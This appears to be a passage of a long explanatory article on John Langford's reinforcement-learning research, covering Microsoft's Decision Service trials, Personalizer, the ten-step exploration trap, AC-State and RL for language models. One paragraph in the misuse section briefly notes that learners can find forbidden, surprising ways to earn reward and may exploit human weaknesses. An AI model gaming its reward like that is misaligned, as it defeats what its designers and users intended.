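Much of the design is meant to prevent mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues had seen in earlier projects. For example, some systems stored a reference to a database instead of the features themselves, and the database had changed by the time anyone trained on the records. The design avoids this by saving everything when the system makes a choice.

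They also simulated a subtler error, in which the log marks the story that the random draw selected and the learner uses the mark as if it were a feature of the story. The recorded click or non-click always belongs to the marked story, so the mark looks extremely informative. But the mark does not exist when the policy chooses a story for a new reader. The click rate they estimated in training was almost 8.7 times the rate on test data.

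An hour is enough to get the software running. Automatic setup took about six minutes, and the hosted version available in 2017 needed only a few lines of JavaScript and, in the simplest case, an RSS feed of the site's content. Learning something useful may take much longer on a small site. Agarwal and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for simple linear models: before the world changes, the site should collect many more clicks than the number of actions times the number of features. With 20 stories and 1,000 features, that means well over 20,000 clicks. If 5% of visitors click, a site with a thousand visits a second gets 20,000 clicks in under seven minutes, but a site with 10,000 visits a day needs 40 days. The stories would be out of date by then, so the smaller site would have to use far fewer features.

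The rule looks cautious, at least for beating a simple baseline. When they trained a policy from scratch on a recorded day of MSN traffic, it overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 visits, or about a minute of traffic at a thousand visits a second. By the end of the day, it was an estimated 42% ahead. That estimate excludes the third of choices that the live site made at random.

### The MSN result

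MSN began testing the system in September 2015, according to Microsoft Research's project history. The result that Langford's team usually cites comes from a two-week A/B test that December. One group of visitors saw the stories in the editors' order, and another saw them in the order chosen by the Decision Service. Agarwal and colleagues reported that the click rate on the tested part of the homepage was more than 25% higher with the service, with daily gains ranging from 18% to 55%. Based on offline experiments, they attributed about half of the gain to readers' demographics and half to their reading history. In 2017 Agarwal and Langford reported a 26% gain, which is probably the same result with different rounding.

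Microsoft was measuring its own system, but the test was well designed, and a gain on every day is unlikely to be luck. The editors' ranking was also a strong baseline because it had beaten several earlier attempts at machine learning, though Agarwal and colleagues did not explain how those attempts worked or why they failed. The test compared a personalized page with the editors' ranking, but not with a supervised model trained on the same clicks without exploration, so it can't show how much of the 25% gain came from exploration.

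It is also unclear how much of MSN the system took over. According to the paper's abstract, it had handled all traffic on the site since January 2016, and the project history also gives 100%. But according to the body of the paper, MSN had made it the default for logged-in users and was still experimenting with others.

Their first experiment had gone badly because they coded a click as 0 and no click as −1, instead of 1 and 0. Both scales rank the stories in the same order, but on the −1 scale nearly every reward is −1, which importance weighting then magnifies. With a click rate of 5% and a probability of 0.1, the estimate needs about 17 times as many records to be equally accurate. The tutorial's "recipes" were meant for practical details like this, since the basic theory gives no reason to prefer either scale.

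Editors also kept some important slots on the page for themselves, which limited both the damage the system could do and the gains. Each time they gave up a more important slot, clicks and engagement rose significantly.

### Xbox and surface.com Japan

Rafah Hosn, who worked with Langford as program manager to turn the research into a product, described two later trials on the Microsoft Research podcast in May 2019. On the Xbox home screen, the system personalized two of the three or four slots at the top. It received six million events a day, a fraction of Xbox's traffic, and went "from cold to very warm" in a couple of hours, or about 500,000 events at that rate. Hosn did not define "very warm" or say how much the personalization improved anything, so her account is evidence only of how fast the system learned.

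Her other, much more dramatic figure came from the Japanese site for Microsoft's Surface computers, where the system arranged four boxes on a page to suit each visitor. Hosn said that in a short A/B test against the designers' fixed layout, the system produced an 80% lift from only 2,500 events.

The 80% lift she reported is much weaker evidence than the MSN test. She did not say what rose by 80%, how the events were divided or how uncertain the result was, and these details matter a great deal with so little data. If half the events went to each version, the measure was clicks and 1% of visitors clicked on the designers' layout, the lift would be from about 12 clicks to 22, which could well be chance. If 10% clicked, it would be from 125 to 225, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even a real improvement might have come from showing everyone one better layout, without personalization.

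### Personalizer and Vowpal Wabbit

Langford told SuperDataScience that consulting was fun but that anyone who wanted a big impact needed a platform. Microsoft released a public preview of a hosted version, the Custom Decision Service, in May 2017. *Online Learning & Custom Decision Services* (Cozowicz and Langford, 2017) presented it to software developers as a way to use interactive learning without building the whole loop themselves. By 2019 it had become Azure Personalizer, part of Microsoft's cloud platform. A customer sent in features, got back an action and later reported a reward. Langford said that his first attempt at personalization took something like six months, and that Personalizer could make it a one-day project.

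Langford's teaching at ICML now centred on Personalizer. Vowpal Wabbit's *Real World Reinforcement Learning Workshop* (2019), held one afternoon in June, was intended to make reinforcement learning accessible to people without machine learning expertise. After an hour on the ideas and half an hour on the service, participants set up a free copy of Personalizer, wrote a first application and used recorded data to improve its policy. Langford opened a later ICML workshop, on Personalizer and Vowpal Wabbit, with a talk titled *Introduction* (2021), and another workshop followed in 2022.

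Personalizer did not last much longer. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers have been unable to create new Personalizer resources since 20 September 2023, and the service was due to retire on 1 October 2026. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists the same date. That date has passed, so the service is now closed if Microsoft kept to its schedule. The notices give no reason. Two other Azure services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, were due to close the same day, so Microsoft may have been trimming its product range rather than judging contextual bandits. Still, the closure is a setback for Langford's plan to spread the method through a platform.

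Vowpal Wabbit has outlasted it. Langford wrote the original code for an internal competition at Yahoo to predict clicks on adverts. The code performed very well, but Yahoo used a system by a West Coast team that sat next to the people running the competition, so he asked the company to release his code. The name combines the killer rabbit from a Monty Python film, Elmer Fudd's way of saying "rabbit", and the vorpal sword in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

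The Python package *vowpalwabbit 9.11.2* came out on 7 March 2026 (Graham, 2026). Vowpal Wabbit runs on Linux, macOS and Windows and supports recent versions of Python, so someone is still maintaining it. It supplies the learning algorithms, which Langford called "a small component of a complete system". Former Personalizer customers who switch to it need another way to log their choices, join the rewards to those choices and deploy new models.

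## The limits he described in 2019 and his teaching since

In 2019, while Microsoft was launching Personalizer, Langford publicly explained what reinforcement learning could not yet do. He gave interviews to Microsoft Research in May and SuperDataScience in July. In June he spoke at an ICML workshop whose programme, *Reinforcement Learning for Real Life* (ICML, 2019), described the field as "far from being widely deployed". In the abstract of his talk, *How do we make Real World Reinforcement Learning revolution?* (2019), Langford asked what it would take to make the method "more mundane and commonly applied than Supervised Learning".

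One obstacle was skill. He told Microsoft Research that the statistics of supervised learning are fairly straightforward, but with reinforcement learning "there's some real traps out there".

### The ten-step example

As an example of a trap, he described a learner that makes ten moves, each left or right. If it goes left first, it gets a small reward immediately and nothing afterwards. If it goes right first, it gets nothing until the end, and then a big reward only if every later move was correct. He said many algorithms just learn to go left.

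Suppose the small reward is 1 and the big one is 100. After going right, the learner has nine more moves, which it can make in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and only one of them leads to the big reward. If it makes those moves at random, going right earns 100/512, or about 0.2, on average, while going left earns 1. So the learner's early experience favours left, and the more it goes left, the less chance it has of finding the 100.

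Removing the small reward would help only a little. A learner that makes all ten moves at random finds the right sequence about once in 1,024 attempts. With 20 moves it needs about a million attempts, and with 30 about a billion.

In an earlier blog post on research strategy, Langford had separated these two difficulties. He called a problem "antishaped" if its short-term rewards point away from the long-term ones, and a "keylock" problem if the learner has to find an exact sequence, like a safe's combination. He published simple versions of both and reported that popular algorithms commonly needed exponentially many samples to solve them. A reader named Tom objected in the comments that programs for solving logic puzzles also face a problem that is intractable in the worst case, yet had improved enormously because hard cases are rare in practice. Langford replied that, in his experience,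 short-term rewards often do conflict with long-term ones. He also thought a lack of information was harder to get around than a lack of computing power, since a faster computer does not help a learner that has never seen the big reward.

Systematic exploration does help, provided that the learner can tell where it is. Suppose every wrong move leads to the same dead end, which the learner recognizes. The learner can then return to the furthest point it has reached, try the move it has not tried there, and find the whole sequence in at most 20 attempts. If each of the 1,024 sequences led somewhere different, no strategy could do this. So the difficulty depends on how many distinct situations there are and whether the learner can recognize them.

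### Scarce data and lasting effects

A game-playing program can make a billion attempts, but each attempt by a live system involves a real person. If a health app gives one piece of advice a day, a ten-step sequence takes ten days, and 1,024 attempts at it with one user would take 28 years. Conditions also change in the meantime. Langford told Microsoft Research that simulators usually stay the same throughout training, whereas real problems have "all kinds of non-stationarities".

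He gave practical advice on the workshop's panel, according to the notes of an attendee, Abel (2019). His first principle was to frame the problem correctly, which he said mattered more than anything else. He advised teams to set the problem up so that no action is catastrophic before applying reinforcement learning. He said typical systems looked ahead minutes, hours or days, because data become harder to get as the horizon grows.

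Contextual bandits avoid the ten-step trap by counting only the reward of the next action, so they are the wrong tool when actions have lasting effects. Kirill Eremenko, the host of SuperDataScience, suggested using one to run a warehouse, and Langford said he wouldn't, because a warehouse is "a stateful question". He had the same doubt about factories. If a manager sends every worker to the first truck, that truck gets unloaded quickly, but the next one has to wait. A bandit would attribute the fast unloading to the first decision and the delay to the second.

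### Learners that live once and simulators that reset

Eremenko's warehouse was simulated, which led Langford to raise what he called one of his pet peeves. Reinforcement learning researchers often want an agent that lives only once, a setting he called "YOLO", for "you only live once". If such an agent goes left, it has to estimate what would have happened if it had gone right. In a simulator, the program can reset to the same point, go right, and observe the result.

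Langford thought many people with simulators were ignoring this advantage. They had read about the program that mastered Go and wanted to use reinforcement learning, so they picked well-known algorithms such as DQN and policy gradient, which suit an agent that can't return to an earlier point and try again. The Go program relied on going back and trying alternatives. His complaint was about efficiency, and a team whose simulator needs little compute may not care that its algorithm wastes attempts.

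Resetting does not solve the ten-step problem by itself, because the learner still has to find the one continuation in 512 that leads to the reward. Learning to search, a method that Langford and Hal Daumé taught in 2015, adds a reference policy, which is a rule that already does well on the training problems. If the reference policy makes the right moves, the learner can try left and right at each of the ten positions and let the reference policy finish. That takes 20 runs, but someone has to supply the reference policy.

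### From Markov decision processes to contextual decision processes

Langford told SuperDataScience that researchers had largely solved exploration in Markov decision processes, where the learner always knows which state it is in. The learner builds a model of the states it knows, plans a route out of them, gathers information about the states beyond them, and repeats.

He objected that the amount of data needed grows with the number of states. A camera with a million pixels can produce at least 2^1,000,000 different images, even if each pixel is only black or white. The learner never gets the same image twice, so if it treats every image as a state, it is always in a new state. "It's ridiculous," he told Microsoft Research. He had once been part of a breakthrough on Markov decision processes, but for this reason he decided that it was meaningless. Around 2007 he turned to contextual bandits.

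The objection applies to algorithms that keep separate records for each state. By 2019, neural networks had learned to play Atari games from screen images by generalizing from one image to similar ones. But such programs were not guaranteed to explore well, and could still fail on a keylock problem.

As a replacement, Langford proposed the contextual decision process. The learner repeatedly gets an observation and picks an action, perhaps ten or a hundred times, and then receives a reward that may depend on everything it saw and did. The main assumption is that a small number of hidden, or latent, states generate the observations. A robot in a building with 50 rooms may see millions of different images, but if only the room matters, there are 50 latent states. Once the robot can tell which images belong to the same room, it can explore systematically, much as in a Markov decision process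 with 50 states.

In July 2019 he described this work as "mostly theory", but he expected "a dramatic change in our capabilities in the near future".

### Misuse, fairness and a possible AI winter

When Microsoft Research asked what kept him up at night, Langford said that anyone who understands the potential of AI knows "there are negative ways to use it". He called AI a tool that people should use responsibly, reducing the harms they can foresee. His example of progress was a 2018 paper he co-wrote on fair classification, which showed how to turn any supervised learning algorithm into a fair one without changing its inner workings. He said that this addressed only "a narrow piece of ethics around AI". The method helps a well-meaning company avoid treating groups unequally once the company has decided what counts as fair, but it doesn't address people who want to cause harm.

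His teaching offers very little on the wider risks of AI. He did not discuss AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, or that people can no longer control, in either interview. He told Microsoft Research that reinforcement learning "can actually surprise you" with solutions nobody had thought of, and he presented this mainly as a strength. It is also a hazard, because the designer might have forbidden a surprising way of earning a reward. At the workshop, someone in the audience suggested that algorithms might increasingly exploit human weaknesses, and asked how far ahead they could look when people are involved. In Abel's notes, Langford answered only the question about looking ahead.

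He was more worried about overpromising. He enjoyed the successes in games, but AI had crashed once before, and he thought it could happen again now that "AI" was a buzzword. He saw "a lot of froth" but also some techniques that were creating real value. If enough of those succeeded, he said, there might be no AI winter, just "a long summer". In his blog post, he had also worried that funding might run out before labs that started with games reached useful applications, but more than seven years later, no winter has come.

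### How to find a latent state

Langford and Agarwal (2019) divided the field into contextual bandits, imitation learning and strategic exploration in their December webinar, *Foundations of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Strategic exploration covers problems like the ten-step example. Langford (2021) predicted in a keynote, *Key research challenges for real world reinforcement learning*, that the method would become "a ubiquitous method to improve systems".

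By then he was working on how to find latent states in practice, which became the subject of his next ICML tutorial. Langford and Lamb (2023), in *Discovering Agent-Centric Latent Dynamics in Theory and in Practice*, compared a latent state to the state of a game engine, the part of a video game that keeps track of what matters for play. The rest is mostly graphics and sound. When a 1993 game came out again in 2019 with similar play but new graphics, it grew from 8 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes. That example comes from Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, a paper Langford co-wrote. It introduced the tutorial's central method, AC-State, which works like this:

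1. The learner acts, at random in the simplest version, and records each image and action.
2. A neural network called the encoder, *f*, gives each image *x* one of a limited number of labels. These labels are the latent states.
3. A second network sees the labels of two images taken *k* steps apart and predicts the first action the learner took after the earlier one.
4. Training improves the prediction while keeping the number of labels small.

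The loss to minimize is −log P(*a*ₜ | *f*(*x*ₜ), *f*(*x*ₜ₊ₖ); *k*), which is low when the network gives a high probability to the action *a*ₜ that the learner took. The picture on a television behind a robot arm does not help the network infer how the arm moved, so the encoder does not need to record it. The labels are limited because an encoder without a limit could copy the whole image.

Looking only one step ahead is not enough. In a corridor of six rooms, where the learner stays put if it walks into an end wall, an encoder could label the rooms A, B, C, A, B, C. Going from A to B always means a move to the right, from B to A a move to the left, and so on, so three labels are enough to predict every move, even though rooms 1 and 4 share a label. But a learner that starts in room 2 and takes two steps can reach room 4 by going right twice, or room 1 by going left and then walking into the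 wall. Both cases look like "B to A in two steps", so the encoder has to separate the two rooms to predict the first move.

Lamb and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake on a real robot arm with nine positions. They recorded 14,000 images over six hours, with a television, flashing lights and people in the background. A one-step version merged three positions that were far apart, while AC-State identified all nine correctly.

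They also tested exploration in a maze where a third of the actions sent the learner back to the start. The chance of making 20 random moves without a reset is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. After 25,000 steps, a learner that moved at random had reached no more than a quarter of the maze, while one that used AC-State to pick rarely visited places and plan routes to them had reached all of it. The second learner was using the exploration strategy from Markov decision processes, with states it had discovered itself.

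In his New York University talk *Discovering an agent's controllable latent state*, Langford (2022) said that this kind of discovery takes "a few thousand steps". That fits a simpler maze test, which took 3,000. But the proof assumes unlimited data, a finite number of latent states and actions with predictable effects. It also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that can break or get stuck. Lamb and colleagues said that arms with many joints, or robots that handle several objects, would have too many states. A warehouse also has too many states, so the method did not yet fill the gap Langford had pointed out in 2019.

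*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) found a flaw in the theory as well. AC-State can fail in periodic environments, such as one where the learner can return to a place only after an even number of moves. Looking further ahead does not fix this. The paper's remedy is to also require that the next latent state be predictable from the current one and the action.

Langford has since moved this work to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. On his CV, he describes his most recent programme as translating latent state discovery into "the core representations powering today's models". A standard transformer can access every earlier word in its input, so it has little need to compress those words into a compact state. His recent papers include *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) and *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language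 Models* (2026).

### The forecast and what happened

In July 2019 Langford told SuperDataScience that reinforcement learning would become "a more dominant paradigm in the future", and for language models it has. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), wrote that in 2025 reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became "the de facto new major stage" of training. In this stage the model works on problems such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and a program checks its answers and supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning has not replaced learning from human examples, because this stage is added to earlier ones and models still start by learning to predict text, most of it written by people.

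These tasks are on the simulator side of Langford's distinction because a model can attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point. To train its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled a group of answers to each question and rewarded those that beat the group's average. The algorithm is a form of policy gradient, one of the methods Langford had associated with living once, but comparing answers within a group requires being able to start the same problem again.

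Pretraining also makes the exponential search much less of a problem. A learner that picks the right move 90% of the time at each of ten steps gets the whole sequence right 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random moves. Pretraining partly fills the role that the reference policy has in learning to search.

This success counts somewhat against Langford's doubts about perfecting methods in artificial settings first. But his main concern was that skills learned in a simulator might not carry over to reality, and mathematics mostly avoids that problem because a proof that is correct in training is also correct outside it.

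Learning live from users has progressed more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a January 2026 survey by Gazi, Guo and colleagues, found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the learner can interact extensively with its environment or a good simulator, and where conditions change little. Limited interaction and changing conditions, which Langford had named as obstacles in 2019, remain the two main ones, especially when learning from people.

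One of their examples is HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Its first users were sedentary adults in the American Midwest, and later versions were for adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest and adults with obesity in the Southwest. What the system learned from one group may not suit the next, and users who get too many badly timed messages may delete the app. Researchers often cannot change the learning algorithm once a clinical trial has started.

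The survey also supports Langford's view of where bandits fit. Gazi and colleagues describe adaptive experiments as a mature use of reinforcement learning. These experiments usually make one decision per person, and researchers often treat them as contextual bandits. Apps like HeartSteps make many decisions about the same person, and the bandit model is unlikely to hold there. However, the survey lists planning over a shorter horizon than the true one as a common way to cope with scarce data. This makes learning less noisy but favours short-term results. A bandit is the extreme case of a shortened horizon, so it may sometimes be reasonable even when actions have lasting effects.

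Langford's own hopes in 2019 were mostly about live learning. He told Microsoft Research to imagine that "every computer interface learns to adapt to you", and that a digital avatar would gradually learn to book the flights you want. Rewards from a program that checks proofs cannot teach a system which flight a particular person would prefer. Language models may still help. Gazi and colleagues suggest using what these models have already learned to reduce the data a live system needs. Langford had told SuperDataScience about a similar approach, in which a team first trains a deep network on other data, then uses it to learn quickly from real users.
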